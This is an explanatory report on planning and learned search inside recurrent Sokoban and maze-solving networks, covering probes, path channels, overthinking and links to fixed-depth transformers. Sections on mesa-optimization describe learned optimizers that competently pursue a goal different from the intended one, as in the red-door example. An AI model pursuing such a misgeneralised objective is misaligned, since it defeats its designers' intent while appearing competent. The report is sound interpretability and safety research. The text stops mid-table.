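# Learned search in recurrent puzzle-solving networks, and what it says about fixed-depth transformers

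## Why would it matter whether a network is recurrent?

A recurrent neural network repeatedly applies the same operations to its own results. Small recurrent networks trained on mazes or on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban form plans in their internal activity and solve more puzzles when they run for longer. Most language models, the systems behind chatbots, are transformers, which pass each input once through a fixed stack of layers. Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about language models from the puzzle networks. This matters for AI safety because a network that searches for ways to reach a goal may pursue the wrong goal skillfully, and knowing which designs make such a search likely would help.

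### Layers, attention and the forward pass

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine a list of numbers into a new list, which it passes to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, vary with the input. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

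A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It makes one forward pass for each token it writes, then adds that token to the input for the next pass. Within a pass, every token position has its own activations. A transformer layer has two parts, as Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) describe in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*. The attention part brings information from earlier positions to the current one, giving more weight to the positions that match best. The feedforward part then transforms each position separately.

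In an ordinary, fixed-depth transformer, engineers choose the number of layers before training. Every input passes through all of them, and each layer has its own weights.

### One block three times, or three layers once

Suppose a player stands at the left end of a corridor of five squares, and the task is to mark the squares the player can reach. The activations start as 1 0 0 0 0. A block of the network gives an open square a 1 if it or a neighbour already has one. Applying the block once produces 1 1 0 0 0, applying it twice produces 1 1 1 0 0, and applying it three times produces 1 1 1 1 0.

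A recurrent network can apply a rule three times by using a single block whose output returns as its input. A feedforward network, which has no such loop, can do the same with three layers that each contain a copy of the rule. With *h* for the activations and *f* for the block, the recurrent network computes *f*(*f*(*f*(*h*))) and the feedforward network computes *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*h*))). These are the same computation when *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ all equal *f*. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020) calls converting a recurrent network into a feedforward one in this way "unrolling", and points out that it works for any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps.

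The recurrent network has weight sharing, meaning it uses the same weights at several points in the computation. Without weight sharing, each layer of the three-layer network can learn a different rule. A second layer that covered neighbours two squares away would mark the fourth square one step earlier, at least in a corridor without walls. But training then has to produce a working rule in each layer separately. If all three layers learn the original rule, the fifth square is still unmarked after the last layer. The recurrent network can mark it by running once more, which the three-layer network can't do without a fourth layer.

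The equivalence can also be of little practical use because, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note, the unrolled version of a recurrent network may be too large to build or train. They cite Liao and Poggio's finding that deep image-recognition networks performed about as well with weights shared across layers as without, even though sharing left far fewer weights to adjust.

Engineers can build the same kind of repetition into a transformer by applying one block of layers several times in a forward pass. Such a model is called a looped transformer or, if it is a language model, a recurrent-depth language model. Its effective depth is the number of layers it applies in sequence, counting each repetition. For example, a model with two layers at the start, a block of four that runs eight times, and two layers at the end has an effective depth of 36 but stores weights for only eight layers.

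A network can loop over its layers, which Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) call vertical recurrence in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*. It can also carry a state along a sequence, from one token or move to the next, which they call horizontal recurrence. The Sokoban agents use both kinds of recurrence.

### Plans and search

In this report, a plan is a sequence of future actions represented in a network's activations. Search is more demanding because it requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate them and select one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define plans as sequences of potential future actions, but they credit an agent with planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

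A network can have a plan without any search. Suppose a network were trained on only eight mazes, each with an entrance of a different colour. It could end up storing one route per colour. Given the green maze, its activations would hold "left, left, up, right" before the first move. Researchers could read out the route with a probe, a simple model (usually a linear one) trained to extract particular information from activations. They could also make a causal intervention, changing the activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. If they replaced "up" with "down", the player would go down. Together, the tests would confirm that the network holds a plan and that the plan drives its behaviour. But the activations would never have held any other route for that maze, and the network would fail on a ninth maze.

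A network that searched the green maze might end with the same four moves in its activations. The evidence for search would be earlier in the computation, in a second route that was present for a while and some sign that the network dropped it because it led nowhere. Better results with extra running time suggest search but do not prove it, since a network could use the time to analyze the current position in more detail. A network might also do some of both, comparing a few options at one junction and following stored rules of thumb everywhere else.

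### Mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explained why learned search would be a safety problem. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, although its designer was. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally and cannot be determined from good results alone.

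Training is itself a search for weights that score well on an objective that programmers wrote, such as reward in a game. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its target the base objective. If training produces a network that also searches, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the standard by which it compares its options is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good results during training, not one that anyone wrote.

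In their example, a network is trained in mazes where it is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, so training does not distinguish between the two objectives. If the network learned the second one, then in mazes with blue doors and red objects elsewhere, it will navigate to the red objects as skillfully as it reached doors in training. This is more worrying than a network that gets lost, because the network remains competent while pursuing the wrong objective.

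This definition requires an explicit objective as well as search. A maze network could compare two routes using various local cues, without storing a single standard for judging them. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to make behaviour coherently goal-directed, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Finding search inside a puzzle-solving network would therefore establish part of what they feared, but it would not show whether the network has an explicit objective.

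### What favours learned search

The 2019 argument about when training would produce such networks is theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues had no clear example to study, expected the phenomenon mainly in more advanced systems, and called the conditions for it "very poorly understood".

The main consideration is whether training finds good actions in advance and stores the results in the weights as rules of thumb, or the network finds them at run time for the case at hand. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few rules give perfect play. Chess and Go have too many positions for a few rules to be enough, and the best programs of the time used search procedures that programmers had written by hand.

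A small model makes the trade-off precise. Suppose an environment contains *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a total budget *P* of "optimization power", which measures how far it can narrow down the possible policies. Giving the network the ability to do an amount *x* of search at run time costs *f*(*x*) of that budget. Training has to spread the remainder over all *N* situations, whereas the network can apply its whole search ability to whichever situation it meets. The total effort that reaches each situation is

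(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the budget be 1,000 units, and let 5 units of run-time search cost 200. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 100 units per situation and a network with search gets 85. With 1,000 situations the figures are 1 and 5.8. The two options break even at 40 situations, and beyond that search wins by a growing margin.

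The formula depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Real mazes have a lot in common, and a rule such as "ignore dead ends" helps in all of them. Where such rules transfer well, there is less pressure to learn search than the formula implies. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call the formula a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

In their view, pressure towards compact algorithms also favours search. A general procedure for solving mazes is shorter to write down than the list of turns through one long maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce the general procedure even from a single maze. They name weight sharing as one constraint that creates this preference. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because search is slower than applying stored rules of thumb.

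Architecture also matters, partly because a network can learn only algorithms it can run. Hubinger and colleagues think recurrent networks are more likely to learn search because they can run a wide range of computations. A recurrent network can also save intermediate results and return to them, so a computation can continue after the network produces an output. The closest existing examples they could cite came from meta-learning, where networks train on many tasks so that they can learn new ones quickly. Two research groups had reported networks that seemed to run their own learning procedure without any change to their weights. Learned search is less likely to emerge if it isn't useful while half-built, because training improves a network through small changes. A network also gains less from learning search if programmers supply a search procedure themselves.

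Recurrence therefore matters to the argument in three ways: through shared weights, the range of possible computations, and memory. A transformer may have some of these features and lack others, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Four things that recurrence can supply

Running a block again gives a network more serial steps, which are steps that each need the result of the one before. In the corridor, the fourth square depended on the third. Serial steps that take place in activations rather than in written text are called hidden serial steps. An ordinary transformer has them too, since its layers run in order, but within one forward pass it cannot take more of them than its layers allow. A longer prompt does not raise this limit, because the transformer processes the extra positions in parallel.

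Recurrence also makes a network reuse one procedure. Whatever the block learns is available at every repetition, including repetitions beyond the number used in training. An ordinary transformer layer applies the same weights at every token position, but different layers have separate weights. Several layers may come to do the same job, but each has to learn it separately. Reuse helps only when the same operation is useful repeatedly, and van Bergen and Kriegeskorte stress that not every deep computation breaks down that way.

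A recurrent agent can keep a state from one move to the next, so it can continue a half-finished plan instead of starting afresh. A transformer has part of what it needs to do this. As it writes, it stores data from every layer at every earlier token in a key-value cache, which attention consults at each new token. Zhu and colleagues treat this cache as the transformer's state. *T^2MLR* (2026), by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, points out that early layers at the current token cannot directly access what deeper layers worked out at the previous one, even though those results are in memory. The output of layer 20 at one token is available from layer 21 upwards at the next, but never to layer 5. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a standard transformer as discarding its latent state between positions. This is a fair description of the missing path from late layers back to early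 ones, although the cached data does survive. Late layers can reach early layers at later tokens only through the written token, so written reasoning, or chain of thought, needs separate treatment.

Fan and colleagues measured how much the gap can reduce accuracy. They trained small models to follow programs of 100 simple statements that set, raised, lowered and tested variables. In an ordinary transformer, each update pushes a variable's current value one layer higher, until no layers remain. With three variables, a four-layer transformer reached 33.7% accuracy and an eight-layer one 47.4%. A modified version in which every layer could use all earlier results, including those from deep layers, reached 99.1%. The modification added both a lasting state and a longer chain of serial steps, so the experiment does not show which one improved accuracy.

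Finally, recurrence lets a network vary how much computation it does. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent image classifier that ran until its confidence in an answer passed a threshold, which took few steps for easy images and more for hard ones. By changing the threshold, its designers could match the accuracy of each of three feedforward networks of different sizes, using about the same amount of computation on average. Variable running time can also allow extrapolation, which is solving problems larger or harder than any in training, often by running more iterations. Within one forward pass, an ordinary transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, however easy or hard the token is.

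A network can have some of these properties without the others. A looped transformer that always repeats its block eight times gains serial steps and reuse, but its amount of computation stays fixed. The design Cai and colleagues propose passes a result from the middle layers at one token to an earlier layer at the next, so it carries a state forward, but each token still goes through the layers only once. Adding layers to an ordinary transformer gives it more serial steps but none of the other three properties.

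## What was found inside recurrent Sokoban agents?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved again, which makes the level unsolvable unless that corner is a target. The general form of the game is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems believed to be very hard. Most levels in this section are 10 by 10 squares, including a wall around the edge, with four boxes and four targets.

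Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained neural networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The network received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for each box on a target, and a small penalty for every step. Training made well-rewarded moves more likely. "Model-free" means that the network had no simulator for trying out moves in advance and no built-in search procedure, so any planning had to develop in the weights during training.

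### Nine layers for every move

Their best design is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each layer's activations form 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. This operation is a convolution, and its weights form a kernel. The corridor rule from the previous section is a simple one-dimensional case. "LSTM" stands for long short-term memory, a recurrent unit with gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add.

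A DRC(*D*, *N*) has *D* layers and runs the whole stack *N* times before each move. Each layer has its own weights and reuses them at every repetition, or tick. The main agent in this research is DRC(3,3). At the end of each tick, the top layer's output returns to the bottom layer, so the agent applies nine layers in sequence before each move while storing weights for only three. It also keeps its activations between moves, so by the tenth move it has applied 90 layers in sequence.

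A convolution carries information only to neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to work out a long route. One extra connection gives every square a summary of the whole board, but the summary leaves out where things are.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Two networks with some built-in structure for planning solved 84% and 56%. After training with four boxes, the agent's performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

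Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planning agent should generalize to new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. To test the use of extra time, they gave trained agents up to ten thinking steps at the start of a level, during which the agent receives the same board again and can compute but not move. DRC agents then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels with the same weights, while an LSTM without the board-shaped layout did not improve.

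Planning would explain the gain, but the agent might instead have used the time to analyze the current position in more detail. Deciding between these explanations required examining the activations.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) agent. They then trained one linear probe to predict from which direction, if any, the agent will later step onto a given square, and another to predict in which direction, if any, a box will later leave it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only the 32 numbers a layer stores at that square. These probes did far better than probes that received the raw board, so the agent's own computation must have supplied most of the information. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which means that each square's part of the plan is stored at that square.

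The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in 1,000 episodes and read the plan after each tick. They measured the plan's quality by its F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The score rose over the 15 ticks, meaning the arrows came closer to what the agent would do later, while the board stayed the same. A closer analysis of the current position would not obviously produce this pattern.

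A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections turned these into 200 levels of each type. On the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for moving along it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

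| Layer changed | Agent walks the long path | Same, with random directions | Box takes the long route | Same, with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes of similar size sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between random probes. The result for boxes at layer 1 is therefore the weakest in the table, and the results at layer 3 are the strongest.

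Handcrafted levels with two clear routes are an easy test, and in the same period Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, ran a harder one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they trained a DRC(3,3) for two billion steps, released it publicly and probed it on the hardest standard levels. Their probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they changed the activations to send a box in a different direction, the agent's action changed accordingly in 49.3% of cases on average.

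Some attempts failed because the new direction would have made the level unsolvable, for instance by pushing a box against a wall when the box later had to move away from it. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. This raised the success rate to 82.5%, though allowing three attempts also makes the test easier to pass.

The two groups' results on the agent's own path seem to conflict. Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent in over 90% of their levels, whereas attempts to change the FAR.AI agent's walking direction worked in only 7.1% of cases on average. One explanation, from later work at FAR.AI, is that the activations for the agent's path affect its next move only when it isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' handcrafted levels, the agent was walking towards the boxes when the researchers intervened,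 but the FAR.AI test included moves in which it was pushing one.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Six thinking steps at the start raised the FAR.AI agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, largely because the agent made fewer hasty pushes. In levels that it solved only with thinking time, it placed its first box about four steps too early when it had none. In one such level, it moved the wrong box first, then blocked the way for a third box while pushing a second towards its target. After six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them. However, the success rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the agent failed one level with 32 steps that it had solved with none.

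Even without any thinking steps, the agent sometimes walked in a circle back to its starting point without touching a box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that training had favoured this "pacing" because it gives the network more ticks before it makes a move it cannot undo.

Several results support the idea that circling gives the agent extra time to plan. Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, when a bad push does the most damage. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. The researchers also replaced individual circles with the same number of thinking steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed the same course as before for at least 30 steps. On hard levels, plans were worse at the start of a circle than at comparable moments elsewhere, with an F1 score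 of 51% against 68%, but they then improved faster, by 0.96 percentage points per step against 0.60.

In another experiment, the group trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still decreased, these agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent circling or standing still stayed roughly constant.

Some circles are probably accidents, since the improvement in plans during circles overlaps with the improvement at other times. There is also little sign that the network represents that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect pacing reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. Pacing therefore looks like a habit that training rewarded because it gives the network more time to compute, and nothing so far suggests an internal signal for more time.

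### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

Probes can locate a plan but cannot show how the network builds it. To find out how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the same FAR.AI agent in *Interpreting learned search*. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many have a simple meaning. For example, if a "box down" channel is strongly active on a square, a box on that square will move down. They call these path channels and count 59 of them: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later moves, up to about 50 ahead. Having separate long-term channels lets the network plan for two boxes to pass through the same square in different directions at different times.

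The network builds a route in these channels as follows.

1. The first layers that process the image activate short pieces of path. Some lead away from a box and others lead into a target.
2. "Plan extension" kernels lengthen each piece, one square per convolution. They work forward from boxes and backward from targets, so the pieces can meet in the middle.
3. The kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn. A path therefore tends to turn only when it can go no further straight ahead.
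4. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values that stop the extension. If a path runs into a dead end, the same extension kernels carry the negative values back along it and erase it.
5. Where two directions compete on one square, their short-term channels inhibit each other. The stronger one suppresses the weaker one, which the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism.

Other channels copy the box's route into a path for the agent, add the steps the agent needs to reach the box, and select the next move. After the move, the new board image cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

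A three-by-three grid can illustrate this, with the box on A1, the target on C3, and a wall in the middle. The numbers below are invented, and the example ignores where the player has to stand.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box: ↓ and → | → | ↓ |
| **2** | ↓ | wall | ↓ |
| **3** | → | → | target |

At first, the network activates "down" and "right" on the box's square, A1. It also activates "right" on B3 and "down" on C2, the two squares from which one push reaches the target. A single extension then copies "down" from A1 to A2 and "right" from A1 to B1. Working backward from the target, it also copies "right" from B3 to A3 and "down" from C2 to C1. This completes two routes of four pushes each, shown in the table. Half of each route grew from the box and half from the target.

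The two routes compete at A1. Suppose that "down" has an activation of 0.55 there and "right" has 0.50, and that each round doubles each activation and subtracts the other. After one round, the activations are 0.60 and 0.45, and after two they are 0.75 and 0.30. A third round takes "down" above 1 and "right" below 0, so the box will go down.

If a wall is added on C2, the target can no longer start a path from above. "Right" still spreads from A1 to B1 and C1, but both ways forward from C1 are blocked. The walls put negative values on C1, and the extension kernels carry these back to B1 and then A1, so "right" loses before the values for the two directions get close to equal.

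Taufeeque and colleagues tested both parts of this account on the real network. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at the first tick, and the network settled on one during the second step. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. To test dead ends, they used a 20-by-20 level in which a path growing back from the target turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative values spread back to the last junction, and the path then grew along the other branch. When they made the values near the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

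The same change, applied at suitable moments in 512 ordinary levels, prevented the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers think the second figure is lower because negative values also serve other purposes in the short-term channels, such as the competition between directions. They found the same kinds of channels and extension kernels in four more agents trained from different random starting points, and most of these agents also had the winner-takes-all pattern.

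### How much of the plan carries over between moves

Since the agent keeps its activations, it could continue an old plan or build a new one at every move. To find out how much it relies on continuing, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the long-term memory from selected channels by replacing their activations with what the network would have computed from the previous image alone, starting from an empty state. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. Nine layers of fresh computation are evidently not enough for many levels, and the information the agent needs from earlier moves is mostly the plan.

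In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (September 2026), Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues observed plans growing across moves in agents that use no repeated ticks. These agents are related to the DRC, but they run through their layers once per move and pass their state on to the next move. The researchers applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to a two-layer agent and a four-layer agent that used about the same total computation per move. The four-layer agent began with more complete plans, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. Across several computing budgets, recurrent agents stopped benefiting from extra layers at a depth of two to four. A shallow agent seems able to spread its planning over several moves, as long as the early moves don't require the full plan.

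### Is it search?

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not choose among competing plans. They had seen it drop one plan for another, but had never seen it hold two plans at once. They had also looked for a value attached to each plan. A probe on the whole board predicted the agent's own estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but it might have done so just by counting the squares the agent was going to visit. Square-by-square probes showed no sign of separate values for separate plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed also did not depend on how many positions A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. The remaining evidence fitted search and the gradual repair of a single plan equally well.

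Bush and colleagues instead described the process as resembling "parallelized bidirectional search". They saw paths grow from both ends, several paths grow at once, and the agent give up an obvious route for a longer one that worked. These observations came from inspecting examples, and a network that repaired a single plan could also show the last behavior.

The 2025 work on the weights removed one of the main reasons for doubt by showing that two complete routes exist in the activations at the same time, and that cutting the connections between them prevents the network from choosing one. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of all three papers, so this was a change of view within a small community rather than a dispute between rival groups.

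It is less clear whether the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path's activations to a value function, which in ordinary planning programs estimates how good an option is. But one of their experiments shows that the network does not compare the lengths of routes. They placed two unfinished routes in the network's state, one 13 squares long in total and the other seven, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer route. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short route. Both routes extend toward the target at the same time, and a path that connects early and with strong activations suppresses the other.

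A race between paths can still be a form of evaluation. In most levels, the agent's race favours short routes because all paths grow at the same speed. Breadth-first search similarly explores in all directions and accepts the first route that reaches the goal.

The larger difference from textbook search is that the agent plans for each box separately. A program that solves Sokoban usually keeps track of the whole board after each series of pushes, because moving one box can block another. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such record in the agent, and they cannot explain how it decides when to switch between boxes. In one simple level, it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. But thinking time helps it avoid pushes that would block other boxes, so the order of the boxes must have some influence on its plans.

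There is therefore good evidence that the agent searches for a route for a single box, but this does not establish that it searches through complete solutions to a level. The 2025 paper had "learned search" in its title, which the conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), replaced with "planning".

### Where the mechanism fails

If the agent had learned a fully general procedure, it should solve larger levels when given more time. The final part of the network accepts only boards of the original size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a probe that can read the next move from a board of any size. The adapted agent solved some levels three to four times larger than those in training, including one that required 128 thinking steps. But it solved only 64 of 484 human-made levels that were larger than the training boards in both width and height.

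In a zig-zag corridor that allows no real choices, the agent succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it received. The later analysis of the weights showed that each extension of a path weakens the signal slightly, so on large boards the signal fades out before the path is complete. Training on small boards had never required stronger weights. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the state by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zags up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for one 40 by 40 board got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. Repeating a block therefore lets a computation continue but doesn't guarantee that its result survives the extra repetitions.

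The mechanism is also only partly understood. Twenty-one channels have no clear meaning, and the agent sometimes chooses a different route, for no apparent reason, when it starts one square away. Taufeeque and colleagues add that other architectures, or the same one in another game, may learn a different algorithm. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), which looks for planning in language models, notes that both FAR.AI studies concern networks "trained for planning". Almost every Sokoban level rewards planning ahead, whereas most of the text used to train language models does not require it so directly.

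### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

The FAR.AI group chose this agent partly because of the concern that Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019. Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have settled whether mesa-optimizers can exist, writing "We present a mesa-optimizer". As evidence, they cite the agent's planning process and learned value function. They add that its standard for choosing plans already differs from the training reward, though harmlessly. The reward penalizes every step, but the path channels do not represent plan length. In a talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the same group calls the agent a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but refers more cautiously to "sort of a value function".

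One early objection was that extra time might only help the network analyze the current position. The path channels largely rule this out, because they hold future moves that drive the agent's behaviour. A more lasting objection is that the agent may lack the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The aim of bringing boxes to targets is spread over the kernels that start paths at targets, stop them there and select connected paths over others. Nobody has found a separate objective that could be replaced without changing the search. It is also unclear whether the agent would pursue any consistent goal outside Sokoban-like boards.

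*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the FAR AI experiment that led to the Sokoban research, raises a related doubt about a simpler network. That network can connect any two points in a maze, so it is "technically a learned optimizer", but its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems. The Sokoban agent can do more, since it handles several boxes and revises its plans, but its goals are similarly narrow. It shows that ordinary training can produce a search-like process that nobody designed. The danger in the red-door example also required an agent that could remain competent while pursuing an objective different from the intended one. The only known mismatch in the Sokoban agent is its indifference to a plan's length.

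## What did maze-solving networks that can run for longer learn?

The Sokoban agents solved about 5% more levels when they had extra time to compute. Maze networks have gained much more. One network trained only on 9 by 9 mazes solved most of a set of 201 by 201 mazes by running its block more times. The procedure that best matches this network's answers never compares two routes, so its success on larger mazes doesn't show that it learned to search.

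### From small mazes to larger ones

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) asked in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* whether a network could learn from easy problems and then solve harder ones by running for longer. Each of their mazes is a small image with black walls and coloured squares for the start and the goal. The network returns an image of the same size with the shortest path marked, and an answer counts only if every square is right. Unlike the Sokoban agents, the network makes no moves and receives no reward. It is trained to reproduce the correct paths for 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares, then tested on 10,000 mazes of 13 by 13.

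The design, which the group later called a deep-thinking network, starts with one convolutional layer that turns the image into activations. A block of four convolutional layers then runs repeatedly, and three final layers turn the activations into an answer. Running the block ten times gives an effective depth of 1 + 4 × 10 + 3 = 44 layers. Since convolutions apply the same weights at every square, the network can process mazes of any size.

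For comparison, the group trained feed-forward networks with the same layers in the same order but separate weights in each block. The table gives the percentage of 13 by 13 mazes that each kind of network solved after training on 9 by 9 mazes.

| Effective depth (layers) | 20 | 24 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 12.7 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| Feed-forward | 7.9 | 12.4 | 14.7 | 17.7 | 22.5 |

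Both networks in a column take the same number of serial steps, so the difference between them comes from weight sharing. The difference is consistent but modest, at 7 percentage points for 44 layers. Extra iterations had a larger effect. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70% when they ran for five more iterations.

In another of the group's tasks, extra layers helped feed-forward networks less than extra iterations helped recurrent ones. The task was to work out, at each position in a string of zeros and ones, whether the number of ones so far was odd. After training on 32-digit strings, recurrent networks with added iterations solved more than 90% of longer strings. Feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers never solved more than 53% of 40-digit strings.

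The advantage is limited to mazes larger than those used in training. When the group trained both kinds of network on 13 by 13 mazes, both solved more than 97% of new mazes of that size. A fixed-depth network can therefore learn to solve mazes, but in these experiments it did not learn a method that worked well on larger ones.

### Overthinking

Running a network for longer can also make a correct answer wrong. In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, a network's output at the fourth iteration showed two routes leading out of one end of the path. By the seventh iteration it showed the correct path, but by the ninth some squares were wrong again. The group therefore scored each network on its output at the iteration where the network was most confident.

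*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) describes networks that fail completely when they run for far more steps than in training, a problem the paper calls "overthinking". The Sokoban agent had a mild form of this problem when given too many thinking steps. Bansal and colleagues made two changes to prevent overthinking.

The first, "recall", feeds the maze into the block again at every iteration. In the original design, each iteration computes *f*(*h*) from the previous activations *h*, so the block only has the information about the maze that earlier iterations preserved. With recall, it computes *f*(*h*, *x*), where *x* is the maze image. Errors can still build up in *h*, but the block always has access to the original maze.

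The second change is a training objective called "progressive loss". If every training run starts from scratch and ends after 30 iterations, the block can learn behavior that works only at a certain iteration. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the network run for a random number of iterations, treated the result as a new starting point, and trained it to reach the solution after another random number of iterations. Because the block can no longer rely on the iteration count, it has to learn to improve whatever partial solution it receives.

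After training on 9 by 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59 by 59 mazes. Networks with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall failed, as did feed-forward networks of the same depth. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 by 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. These runs took 2,000 iterations, or about 10,000 layers in sequence. In one demonstration, a network solved an 801 by 801 maze after 20,000 iterations.

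The Sokoban agent's paths, by contrast, faded out on large boards. Its training had never required it to keep a partial result for hundreds of iterations, whereas the progressive loss comes much closer to requiring this.

Bansal and colleagues also interfered with the networks while they ran. When they erased all activations after 50 iterations, by which time the network had solved the maze, it solved the maze again. When they replaced the activations with those from a different maze, the network still solved the maze in its input. The network evidently keeps adjusting its state to fit the maze rather than just carrying out a fixed sequence of steps. But many procedures besides search could correct themselves in the same way.

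### Mazes unlike those in training

Larger mazes are harder in only one respect. All of the training mazes also had no loops, so exactly one route led from the start to the goal, and the start always had only one exit. These two features had received little attention. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, changed them one at a time. They tested the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net, and PI-Net, a network by another group. PI-Net searches for a state that its block leaves unchanged, instead of running for a set number of iterations.

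With the two features, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99 when it ran for 3,000 iterations. PI-Net did nearly as well on smaller mazes but got worse beyond 59 by 59.

The researchers then tested mazes whose start square had several exits. On 9 by 9 mazes, the size both networks had trained on, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Errors increased with the number of exits and were often on or next to the start square. Running the networks for longer did not help, and the failure rate stayed about the same in larger mazes.

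Loops reduced DT-Net's accuracy more. Accuracy dropped quickly as the researchers opened more walls, and the network's answers did not change after 30 iterations. In its wrong answers, DT-Net marked the whole loop as part of the path. Dead-end filling, an old method for solving mazes, makes the same mistake.

### Dead-end filling on a small maze

Dead-end filling turns every open square with only one open neighbour into a wall, except for the start and the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the maze below, the start is A3 and the goal is E3.

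| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
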